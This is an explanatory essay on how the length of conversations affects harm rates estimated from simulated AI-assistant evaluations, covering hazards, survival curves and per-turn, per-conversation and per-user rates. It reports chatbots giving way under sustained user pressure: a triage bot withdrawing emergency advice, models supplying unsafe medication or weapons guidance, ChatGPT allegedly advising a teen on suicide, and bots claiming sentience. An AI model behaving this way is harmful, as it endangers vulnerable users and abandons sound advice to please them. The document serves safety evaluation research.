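# Weighting simulated conversations by how long real conversations are

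## Why a simulated harm rate depends on conversation length

Before releasing an AI assistant, developers want to know how often it will harm the people who talk to it, for example by encouraging a delusion or giving advice on self-harm. A common method is to have a second language model play the user, run many conversations between the two, and calculate the percentage in which the assistant behaves harmfully. That percentage depends on both the assistant and the number of turns the tester lets each conversation run, where a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply.

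Some failures appear only after several turns. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots on WhatsApp, one assistant correctly told a simulated patient to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the patient played the symptom down without offering any new clinical information. A test that stopped at the first reply would have counted this conversation as a success.

### The parts of a simulated evaluation

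*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool published on Anthropic's alignment blog, has a fairly typical design. One model reads a description of the behaviour under study and writes scenarios that might bring it out. Another model plays the user in each scenario and talks to the assistant under test. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The headline figure is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

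The simulated user is rarely a neutral stand-in for the public. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, the model playing the user is told which category of harm to aim for and how to apply pressure, while the companion sees only its own character description, the shared dialogue and a fixed prompt to respond. Results can also depend on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the assistant and a set of retail tasks fixed and changed only the simulated user. The assistant's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on which of two versions of Claude Sonnet played the user. The study measured task success, not harm, but there is no obvious reason for harm rates to be steadier.

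A simulated conversation also needs a stopping rule, which determines when it ends. A turn cap sets the maximum number of turns. Testers choose very different caps. The cap is six turns in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), ten in *SIM-UT*, and twenty in an example command from *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for an auditing tool that Anthropic has used on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

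A conversation capped at twenty turns can still end sooner. *SIM-UT* conversations could end early if the chatbot passed the case to a clinician or the simulated patient had no further questions. Bloom stops once the simulated user judges that it has elicited the behaviour, which ended 45% of the runs early in one experiment with a cap of 25 turns. In both designs, conversation length depends partly on how the assistant behaved.

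The judge can label whole conversations or single replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes simulated mental health conversations in which the judge checks every assistant message, and reports the share of messages that comply with policy. The other common measure, the any-turn rate, is the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply. It is the measure most sensitive to conversation length. Judges also make mistakes. The best judge that Gupta and colleagues tried had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, on a sample of only 40 transcripts.

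### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

A lawsuit brought the effect of conversation length on safety into the news. Maria and Matt Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who killed himself on April 11, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and helped him write a suicide letter, in conversations that went back months.

OpenAI responded to cases of this kind on August 26, 2025, in a blog post. *Helping people when they need it most* mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" and lists places where the company's systems fall short. It says the safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", since "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. In the post's example, ChatGPT responds properly to a user's first mention of suicidal intent by recommending a hotline,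 but much later in a long exchange it gives an answer that the safeguards are meant to prevent. In a spokesperson's version of the statement, reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, the safeguards work "best" in short exchanges.

This was an unusually direct admission from a developer, but OpenAI gave no failure rates for short or long conversations and did not say how many turns make a conversation long.

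OpenAI's later posts give some figures, but none of them fills that gap. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce failures, so the remaining 5% or so is weak evidence about ordinary use. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but did not give the rates before and after.

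### More exposure and rising risk

Longer conversations might contain more harm for two reasons. The first is exposure. Each reply is another chance to fail, so a longer conversation is more likely to contain a failure even if every reply is equally safe. The second is rising risk, where later replies are less safe than earlier ones.

Exposure on its own does a lot of work. Suppose each reply has a chance *p* of being harmful, independently of all the others. A conversation of *n* turns stays clean only if every reply is clean, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the any-turn rate is

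1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.1%, or one harmful reply in a thousand, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.999⁵, about 0.5%, in a five-turn conversation and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 9.5%, in a hundred-turn conversation. The second rate is about 19 times the first, although the assistant is no less safe. While the rates are small, the any-turn rate is close to *n* times *p*. In longer conversations it falls below that, because some conversations contain several harms and each conversation counts only once.

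Rising risk is usefully measured by the hazard, a term from survival analysis, which is the statistics of the time until an event. The hazard is the chance that the first harmful reply comes at a given turn, among conversations that have reached that turn without one. In the example above, it is 0.1% throughout. A second, hypothetical assistant has a hazard that is also 0.1% for the first ten turns but then doubles. These numbers are invented to separate the two effects.

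| Turns in the conversation | Any-turn rate, hazard 0.1% throughout | Any-turn rate, hazard 0.1% to turn 10, then 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 17.3% |

A five-turn test cannot distinguish these assistants, however many conversations the tester runs. Testing only at a hundred turns is not enough either, because a constant hazard of about 0.19% per turn would also produce a rate of 17.3%. An assistant with that hazard would fail in nearly 1% of five-turn conversations, about twice the figure in the table. Calculating the rate at one length from the rate at another therefore requires knowing or assuming how the hazard changes in between.

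The same ambiguity applies to OpenAI's hotline example. An assistant that answers well at first and badly after many messages could have a rising risk of bad replies. It could also have a small constant risk, which would sometimes produce the same pattern because most replies in a long conversation come after the first. OpenAI's word "degrade" implies that the risk rises, and supporting that claim requires comparing rates of bad replies at different depths.

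Real data can be more complicated because failures cluster. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests whether replies break stated requirements, used a simulated user to continue benchmark conversations for three turns after the first. Among conversations whose first reply had no violation, 45.9% had at least one in turns 2 to 4. The share with a violation at any single turn was lower, rising from 25.6% at turn 2 to 31.5% at turn 4.

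The per-turn share of violations rose even though the risk of a first violation fell, because that share includes repeat violations. Repeats were common. When the opening reply broke the requirement, 82.4% of conversations had at least one further violation. Of the conversations that began clean, 74.4% were still clean after turn 2 and 54.1% after turn 4. The hazard, which is the chance that a still-clean conversation has its first violation at a given turn, was therefore 25.6% at turn 2 and averaged about 15% at turns 3 and 4. The independence assumption fails here as well, since a steady and independent 25.6% per turn would have led to a violation in 59% of the initially clean conversations by turn 4, compared with the observed 45.9%.

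There is some evidence that replies become less safe later in a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found declining rates of safe responses and attributed the decline to persistent pressure from the user rather than to turn count alone. Longer conversations can also have the opposite effect. Gupta and colleagues tested self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour its own work when asked to judge, and found that attempts to elicit it tended to succeed less often beyond a single turn, because the model had a chance to backtrack. A judge who scores the whole conversation can give credit for backtracking, but an any-turn rate can't reflect it, because later turns don't erase an earlier harmful reply.

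### From the simulation to deployment

Suppose a developer runs every simulation for 20 turns and finds harm in 2.0% of them. This is a good estimate for 20-turn conversations with that simulated user. It applies to deployment only if real conversations also last 20 turns or the developer corrects for the difference. OpenAI's phrase "common, short exchanges" suggests that many real conversations are much shorter.

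If the risk of harm is a constant 0.1% per turn, and 90% of real conversations last 5 turns while the other 10% last 100, the true any-turn rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9.5%, or about 1.4%. Across a million conversations, the 20-turn simulation predicts roughly 20,000 with a harm in them, but the real number is about 14,000. If 30% of conversations were long instead of 10%, the true rate would be 3.2%, and the same simulation would underestimate the rate. The developer needs data on real conversation lengths to tell which case applies, because the simulation doesn't contain that information.

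Running ten times as many 20-turn simulations will estimate the 20-turn rate more precisely but won't narrow the gap. Matching the average length isn't enough either. The conversations in the first mix average 14.5 turns, and under constant risk a 14.5-turn simulation would give 1.4%, which is close to the right answer. But with the hazard that doubles after turn 10, the mix gives 2.2% and a simulation of about 14 or 15 turns gives only 1.9%, because the long conversations account for a disproportionate share of the risk.

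### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know only whether a new model is safer than the old one, not its absolute harm rate. In that case, simulating conversations of the wrong length may not change the answer. If one assistant has a constant hazard of 0.1% per turn and another has 0.2%, the second has a higher harm rate at any length: 1.0% against 0.5% at 5 turns, and 18.1% against 9.5% at 100.

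Gupta and colleagues tested this, again for self-preferential bias, by running their evaluation on four Claude models with caps of 1, 2, 5 and 10 turns. The absolute rates shifted, but the rankings stayed fairly stable, with a Kendall's W of 0.63 (0 means no agreement between rankings and 1 means perfect agreement). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate at every cap. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. It covers only four models and one behaviour, the p-value is 0.06, and all the caps are far shorter than the long conversations that worried OpenAI.

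Which of two assistants has the lower harm rate can, in principle, depend on conversation length. Suppose the first has a constant hazard of 0.1%, meaning a 0.1% chance of failing on each turn if it hasn't failed already. The second has a hazard of 0.05% for the first ten turns and 0.3% after that. In 5-turn conversations, the second fails 0.25% of the time and the first 0.5%. In 100-turn conversations, the second fails 24% of the time and the first 9.5%. A team that tested only short conversations would choose the second, which is less safe for users who have long conversations. Weighting by real conversation lengths is unnecessary for deciding which model is safer if one is safer at every length, but a test at a single length can't establish that.

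In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI similarly described its offline tests as close to a "worst case" and said they typically consisted of very long conversations, which it had seeded with bad behaviour from past models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents scores from earlier models as a guide to relative performance and warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent average traffic.

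Even comparisons between models can be wrong when the test conversations are unlike real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at types of disallowed content whose real frequency had changed by at least half between OpenAI models. OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as chance. Those prompts differ from ordinary traffic in more than length, so the result can't be attributed to length alone.

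OpenAI used a different procedure to get an absolute figure. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic and had the new model rewrite the final reply in each. It estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. This is a rate per reply, and converting it to a rate per conversation or per person takes further steps.

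## Rates per turn, per conversation and per user

Most of the rates that developers and researchers publish are per turn (or reply), per conversation or per user. A rate per reply, such as OpenAI's harassment estimate, doesn't show how many conversations contain a harmful reply or how many people receive one.

The per-turn rate is

harmful turns ÷ all turns.

The per-conversation rate is the any-turn rate, here calculated over real conversations:

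conversations with at least one harmful turn ÷ all conversations.

The per-user rate applies the same rule to people, and it needs a stated period, such as a week or a month:

users with at least one harmful turn in the period ÷ all users active in the period.

### One month counted three ways

Suppose 500 people have 1,000 conversations with an assistant in a month. Of these, 900 last 2 turns and 100 last 40 turns, which makes 1,800 + 4,000 = 5,800 turns. Ten of the long conversations, from 8 people, contain 4 harmful turns each. All other turns are harmless.

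| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers | Length data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per turn | 40 ÷ 5,800 | 0.69% | How often does the assistant give a harmful reply? | The share of all turns that fall in conversations of each length |
| Per conversation | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1.0% | How likely is a conversation to contain a harmful reply? | The share of conversations that have each length |
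| Per user | 8 ÷ 500 | 1.6% | What share of people receive a harmful reply in a month? | The number and lengths of each person's conversations |

The last column matters to a developer who wants to apply harm rates from simulations to real use. In this example, the short conversations are harmless, while harm occurs in 1% of the turns in long conversations (40 of 4,000) and in 10% of the long conversations themselves (10 of 100). Long conversations hold 69% of all turns, so the per-turn rate is 69% of 1%, or 0.69%. They make up 10% of all conversations, so the per-conversation rate is 10% of 10%, or 1%. These shares are not enough to calculate the per-user rate, which also depends on how many users had the harmful conversations. It would be 2% if the ten conversations belonged to ten different people and 0.2% if they all belonged to one.

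A simple identity connects the per-turn and per-conversation rates:

per-conversation rate = per-turn rate × average turns per conversation ÷ average harmful turns per harmful conversation.

The per-conversation rate here is 0.69% × 5.8 ÷ 4 = 1%. The same method gives the per-user rate. People average 2 conversations each, and the 8 people with any harm average 1.25 harmful conversations, so the rate is 1% × 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6%.

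The divisor depends on how harmful turns cluster within conversations. Forty harmful turns could all occur in one 40-turn conversation, for a per-conversation rate of 0.1%, or in forty separate conversations, for a rate of 4%. Assuming that every turn carries an independent 0.69% risk gives 3.7%, nearly four times the true figure in this example. Converting OpenAI's forecasts per 100,000 replies into a rate per conversation likewise requires knowing how often violations cluster.

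The gap also appears in real conversations. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots, and checked them for toxic language with two automatic classifiers. One of these, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' replies, and at least one reply in 5.8% of conversations. On ChatGPT, where the shared conversations average 5.28 turns, it flagged 2.9% of replies and 6.0% of conversations. On Perplexity, a search service with an average of 1.41 turns, it flagged 1.8% and 2.2%. ChatGPT's rate is therefore about 1.6 times Perplexity's per reply and 2.7 times per conversation. By the identity above, flagged conversations contain on average about two and a half flagged replies on ChatGPT and just over one on Perplexity.

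The choice of rate can reverse a ranking. Detoxify, the other classifier, flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies and 3.7% of Grok's, but 4.8% of Claude's conversations and 5.2% of Grok's. A per-turn rate can be higher than the per-conversation rate when the flagged replies are concentrated in a few long conversations. I wouldn't take this as a finding about Claude, since the dataset has only 946 Claude conversations and people who publish their chats aren't typical users.

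### Length-biased sampling

In the worked example, only 10% of conversations are long, but a randomly drawn turn has a 69% chance of coming from one. Statisticians call this length-biased or size-biased sampling. Arratia and Goldstein (2010), in *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility*, illustrate it with a cafeteria survey. Suppose 100 students report how many people sat at their lunch table. Twenty ate alone, twenty ate in groups of four, and the rest ate in twos and threes. Of the 50 tables, 20 (40%) had one person and only 5 (10%) had four. The survey still contains equal numbers of both answers, because all four students at a table of four report it.

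For conversations, let *P*(*n*) be the share that last *n* turns and let *m* be the average length. The share of turns that belong to conversations of length *n* is then

*n* × *P*(*n*) ÷ *m*.

In the example, this is 40 × 0.1 ÷ 5.8, or 69%.

Sampling by turn also makes the average conversation look longer. The average conversation in the example has 5.8 turns, but if a researcher picks random turns from the log and records the length of the conversation each came from, those lengths will average 28.2 turns. The researcher might conclude that people usually talk to this assistant for almost 30 turns, when 90% of conversations end after 2.

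Length bias can be useful in estimating the per-turn rate. A developer estimates this rate by dividing the harmful turns in a sample of conversations by all the turns in it. With an ordinary random sample, this ratio is slightly off on average because both totals vary from sample to sample. Arratia and Goldstein describe a remedy called Midzuno's procedure, in which the developer draws one conversation with probability proportional to its length and the others with equal probability. This makes the ratio unbiased, though the correction is small in a large sample.

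Heavy users create the same bias at the user level, since a conversation or message drawn at random is more likely to come from someone who chats a lot. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One participant supplied 121,415 of the 391,562 messages, and so has 31% of the weight in any share calculated over the pooled messages. For some results, Moore and colleagues instead calculated a rate for each participant and averaged those rates.

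Their data also shows that a rate per reply can be very different from a rate per person. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, but did so at least once in the logs of 18 of the 19 people. Neither figure can be used to estimate how common this is among the public, because the study recruited people who had already come to harm.

### Informative cluster size

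Biostatisticians have the same problem with their data, which often comes in clusters, such as teeth within patients or pups within litters. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, review the case where the outcome for a cluster's members is related to how many members it has, which is known as informative cluster size. For instance, dental patients with few teeth left tend to have the teeth in the worst condition. An average over all teeth gives these patients little weight, while an average over patients counts each patient equally, so the two averages differ no matter how much data is collected.

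*An Association Test for Ordinal Outcomes in Clustered Data* gives an example closer to chatbot use, in which the number of clinic visits a cancer patient makes can indicate how severe the disease is. Conversation length is probably informative in a similar way. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the person or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romantic messages might prolong conversations, or people who were going to talk for a long time anyway might be more likely to send them.

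Two standard methods give clusters equal weight. In *Within-cluster resampling*, Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001) proposed drawing one member at random from each cluster, analysing the sample, and averaging the results over many repetitions. In *Marginal Analyses of Clustered Data When Cluster Size Is Informative*, Williamson, Datta and Satten (2003) showed that weighting each member by one divided by the size of its cluster gives an equivalent answer in large samples, with much less computing.

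In the worked example, resampling draws one random turn from each of the 1,000 conversations. Each of the ten harmful conversations has a 4 in 40 chance of contributing a harmful turn, so on average one of the 1,000 drawn turns is harmful, a rate of 0.1%. Both this and the unweighted rate of 0.69% are rates per turn, but the unweighted rate is the share of all turns that are harmful, while 0.1% is the chance that a random turn from a randomly chosen conversation is harmful.

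The per-conversation rate is 1%, not 0.1%, because it counts a whole conversation as harmful even if only 4 of its 40 turns are. Going from 0.69% per turn to 1% per conversation therefore involves two changes with opposite effects. Giving each conversation equal weight lowers the figure to 0.1%, and then counting every conversation with any harmful turn as harmful raises it to 1%.

If turns in short and long conversations were equally risky, cluster size would not be informative for single turns, and both weightings would give 0.69%. The per-conversation rate would still depend on length, but only because longer conversations have more turns.

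Statisticians have disagreed about whether equal weighting is legitimate. Some object that regressions on cluster averages give biased estimates of the average effect on individuals. *Model-assisted analyses of cluster-randomized experiments* (2021) responds that these regressions typically estimate a different quantity, and that "both can be of policy relevance". *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (2022) likewise says the choice depends on whether a policy maker cares about the clusters or the individuals inside them. I think the right rate for chatbots also depends on the question. A team that reviews flagged replies needs the per-turn rate to predict its workload, while a health regulator needs the per-user rate to estimate how many people are affected.

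The choice of weighting matters more in some datasets than in others. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, a case study of a medical trial called TRIGGER, found that the two weightings gave treatment effects more than 10% apart for some outcomes. It notes that there is no formal test for informative cluster size and recommends comparing the two estimates. A developer whose judge model labels every reply can make this comparison with almost no extra work, since both estimates use the same labels.

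### Counting people

Per-user rates are harder to obtain because they require linking each person's conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 0.076% of the conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs about reality. Privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts, so it doesn't show what share of users had such conversations.

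If the risk were the same and independent in every conversation, someone who had 200 conversations in a year would have a 14% chance of at least one in this category. If instead the same small group of people accounts for most of the cases, far fewer people are affected, but each of them is affected repeatedly.

The per-user rate also depends on the period it covers, and a monthly rate alone isn't enough to calculate a yearly one. In the worked example, 1.6% of users, or 8 people, receive a harmful reply in one month. If the same 8 people do so every month, the yearly rate is also 1.6%. If every user faces an independent 1.6% risk each month, the yearly rate is about 18%.

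The best-known per-user figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, which estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
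| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user share is seven times the message share for psychosis and mania, and five times for emotional attachment. The user share is higher because people send many messages in a week, and a person is counted even if only a few of their messages show signs of a crisis. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, for example, a ratio of seven would mean that a person in the psychosis and mania group sent about 5 messages with such signs. But the published figures for that group, 0.07% and 0.01%, are rounded to two decimal places, so the ratio could be from about 4 to 15.

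The table's two suicide figures use different definitions. The message share includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, while the user share covers only explicit planning or intent. Using the narrower definition for both would lower the message share, so the real gap is probably larger than the threefold one in the table.

The problem sounds less serious as a rate of one message in 10,000 than as a number of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the user shares to roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. OpenAI warns that such rare signs are hard to detect, and that a system sensitive enough to find most real cases will flag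 some false ones.

These figures all measure what people disclose to ChatGPT, not harm by the model, so they would be the same even if ChatGPT had answered every message perfectly. Calculating a harm rate also requires the share of replies that were bad. For real traffic, the post gives only relative improvements, such as a 65% reduction in replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of OpenAI's standards.

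## How the chance of harm changes with turn depth

Studies from 2025 and 2026 contain a fair amount of information about how the hazard changes over a conversation, although most report a quantity other than the hazard.

Let *h*(*t*) be the hazard at turn *t*, and let *S*(*t*) be the share of conversations that would still be free of harm after turn *t* if they all lasted that long. A conversation stays clean through turn *t* only if it gets through each turn on the way, so

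*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

The any-turn rate for conversations of *t* turns is 1 − *S*(*t*). With hazards of 1%, 2% and 4% at the first three turns, *S*(3) is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96, or 93.1%, and the any-turn rate is 6.9%. A plot of *S*(*t*) against *t* is a survival curve. It also gives the hazard at each turn, which is *h*(*t*) = 1 − *S*(*t*) ÷ *S*(*t* − 1). If 90% of conversations are clean after turn 9 and 81% after turn 10, the hazard at turn 10 is 10%.

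The simplest possibility is a constant hazard. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) describes a case where this holds exactly. When replies are sampled independently under identical conditions, the number of attempts until the first unsafe one follows a geometric distribution with a mean of one divided by the hazard. Replies in a conversation aren't independent, because the assistant's input at each turn includes everything that came before. A constant hazard is still a useful baseline, but there is no particular reason to expect one in a conversation.

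### Estimating the curve when conversations end early

Many simulated conversations end before the turn cap without any harm, and statisticians call these conversations censored. One that ends after two turns shows that no harm occurred in those turns, but not what would have happened at turn 3.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator handles censoring by calculating the hazard at each turn only from the conversations that reached that turn without harm. It then multiplies the results as in the formula above. The following example uses 100 invented conversations capped at four turns.

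| Turn | Reached this turn without harm | First harm at this turn | Ended without harm after this turn | Hazard | Still free of harm, *S*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 38 | 2% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 60 | 3 | 17 | 5% | 93.1% |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 18 | 5% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% | 79.6% |

The estimated any-turn rate for four-turn conversations is 20.4%. Harm occurred in 9 of the 100 conversations in this batch, but 9% is too low for four-turn conversations because some of the 38 that ended cleanly after turn 1 might have become harmful had they run for three more turns. Excluding every clean conversation that ended early gives a rate that is too high, 33%, because it leaves only the 9 harmful conversations and the 18 that ran cleanly to the cap.

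A single batch gives an estimate for every length up to the cap, so a tester doesn't need separate simulations for two-turn and four-turn conversations. But the estimates get less precise with depth. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the error of a Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points for the 20.4% estimate. About 70% of the variance comes from turn 4, where only 20 conversations remain.

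The estimator also assumes that conversations that ended early would have been as risky as those that continued, which may be false if, for example, some ended because of harm. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the estimator to the first unsafe turn in dialogues about images. They treat dialogues that are still safe after ten turns as censored, which is fairly harmless because the test was designed to stop at ten turns.

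### First failures and repeat failures

Testers often plot the share of replies at each turn that are unsafe. This share includes repeat failures, so it differs from the hazard, as in the *EUDAIMONIA* results. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both.

A language model wrote 500 medical scenarios, which two physicians reviewed. In each one, a user describes a serious condition, says they intend to treat it themselves, and asks for advice on medication. In the next two turns, the user pursues the same aim in different words. The user's messages were the same for every model, whatever it replied. Eight models each went through all 500 scenarios, for a total of 4,000 conversations. GPT-4o then judged each reply, counting it as unsafe if it gave the user medication guidance they could act on.

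| Turn | Share of replies that are unsafe | Hazard | Any-turn rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 16.5% | 71.6% |

Jamil and Schmitt report the unsafe shares and the final any-turn rate. The hazards are calculated from their counts of each possible sequence of labels. For example, 1,361 conversations had no unsafe reply through turn 2, and 225 of these had their first one at turn 3, so the hazard at turn 3 is 16.5%.

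At turn 3, the unsafe share is more than three times the hazard. Of the 2,122 unsafe replies at that turn, 1,897 (89%) came in conversations that had already contained one. The right figure depends on the question:

- A moderation team that wants to know how many third replies it will have to block needs the 53.1%.
- Someone who wants to know the risk of one more turn for a user who has received only acceptable replies so far needs the 16.5%.
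- The 71.6% is the share of these simulated users who received unsafe guidance at some point.

Jamil and Schmitt also report that 61.4% of conversations with a fully safe first reply later contained an unsafe reply.

Confusing the unsafe share with the hazard leads to large errors. Putting the unsafe shares of 26.4%, 63.0% and 53.1% into the survival formula would give an any-turn rate of 87%, well above the true 71.6%. Unlike the any-turn rate, the unsafe share can go down, as it did here between turns 2 and 3, because some conversations return to safe replies. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2, 495 had a safe one at turn 3.

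The fall in the hazard from 53.8% to 16.5% is harder to interpret. The models may resist better at turn 3, or the conversations most likely to fail may have already done so. This kind of selection definitely explains some of the fall. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the three models with the lowest failure rates, supplied 42% of the conversations that were clean after turn 1 and 61% of those that were clean after turn 2. If the mix of models had stayed the same, the hazard at turn 3 would have been about 25%.

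The rest of the fall happened within models, since all eight had a lower hazard at turn 3 than at turn 2. But the same selection can happen among scenarios. A scenario that is likely to produce an unsafe reply from a given model will often have done so by turn 2, so the scenarios left at turn 3 are less likely to produce one.

The chance of harm also depends on the user's wording. Among conversations with a safe first reply, the share with an unsafe reply at turn 2 ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on how the user rephrased the request. A different sequence of questions in this test could therefore produce a different hazard curve.

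The study also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro looked safer than GPT-5.4 Mini after one turn but was less safe after three. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe first reply in 25.8% of conversations, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini. By the end of turn 3, 97.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's conversations had included at least one unsafe reply, compared with 80.8% of GPT-5.4 Mini's.

The judge probably missed some failures. On a sample of 400 conversations, its labels gave an any-turn rate of 66.0%, while the physicians' labels gave 70.5%. A much bigger limitation is that every simulated user had a serious condition and had said they intended to avoid proper care. Jamil and Schmitt say their rates don't estimate how common such failures are in real use.

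### Fifty-one replies under pressure

Three turns are too few to show what happens in a long conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models in much longer conversations. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply.

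Salmani and Lewis measure depth by counting messages from both sides, starting with the opening request at depth 0, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st. The table converts their results to turns.

| Model | Request | Safe at turn 1 | Safe at turn 6 | Safe at turn 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
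| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The figures for turn 6 come from a separate experiment that followed every branch of a tree of possible conversations, with two alternatives at each message. The number of branches doubles with each message, so following them all becomes impossible at greater depths. For the long conversations, Salmani and Lewis instead sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request.

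The safe share fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the five turns after the first, and by only another 16 to 23 points over the following 45. A test capped at six turns would have caught most of the change, at least with this kind of user.

These figures are shares of replies, and the conversations continued after a first failure, so we can't calculate the hazard from them. But the any-turn rate can't be lower than the unsafe share at any single turn, so at least 85% of Gemma's medical conversations must have contained an unsafe reply by turn 51.

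The safe share in the table gets steadily worse, but this could happen even if the hazard were falling. Suppose that a conversation never recovers once it has turned unsafe, so the safe share at each turn equals *S*(*t*). Gemma's medical conversations would then have an average hazard of about 15% per turn from turn 2 to turn 6, and only about 2% per turn from turn 7 to turn 51. The safe share would keep falling even though the risk of a first failure had dropped by a factor of seven. Real conversations do sometimes recover, so these figures aren't estimates of the true hazards.

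Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the decline to conversation length alone, because several things change together as a conversation continues. The number of turns grows, the user's pressure accumulates, and the assistant's earlier concessions stay in the text it reads before each reply. One of their results suggests that earlier turns affect the replies. Llama Guard generally rated the user's messages as safer later in the conversation, while the assistant's replies continued to get worse. If replies depended only on the latest message, they should have improved too. However, Salmani and Lewis point out that a user can still pursue a harmful aim indirectly, through messages that look harmless to a classifier.

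The study also uses only two requests and a single automated judge, whose labels could be affected by a long hostile conversation. Its simulated user never gives up or changes the subject. Few real conversations are like this, so the results are best read as evidence that safety can decline over 51 turns. They are little help in estimating how often it does in practice.

### Flat, early and two-peaked hazards

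Two other studies estimate hazards directly, but for failures of consistency rather than harm to users. They are still useful because they have enough data to show what shapes a hazard curve can take.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, a model could either take a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. The researchers ran this 84,540 times with eight models and treated taking the small reward as the failure. They describe three shapes:

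- GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat hazard that stayed low throughout.
- Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had an early peak, with most of its risk in the first two or three steps.
- Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505 had two peaks, one at the start and another in roughly the last six steps.

The boundaries between these groups are blurry. Qwen3-235B appears among the flat models in one part of the paper and among the early-peak models in another. The shapes depended on the instructions as well as the model. The instructions gave the models various personas, such as a child who craves marshmallows, and removing the personas suppressed the early peak and flattened the curve.

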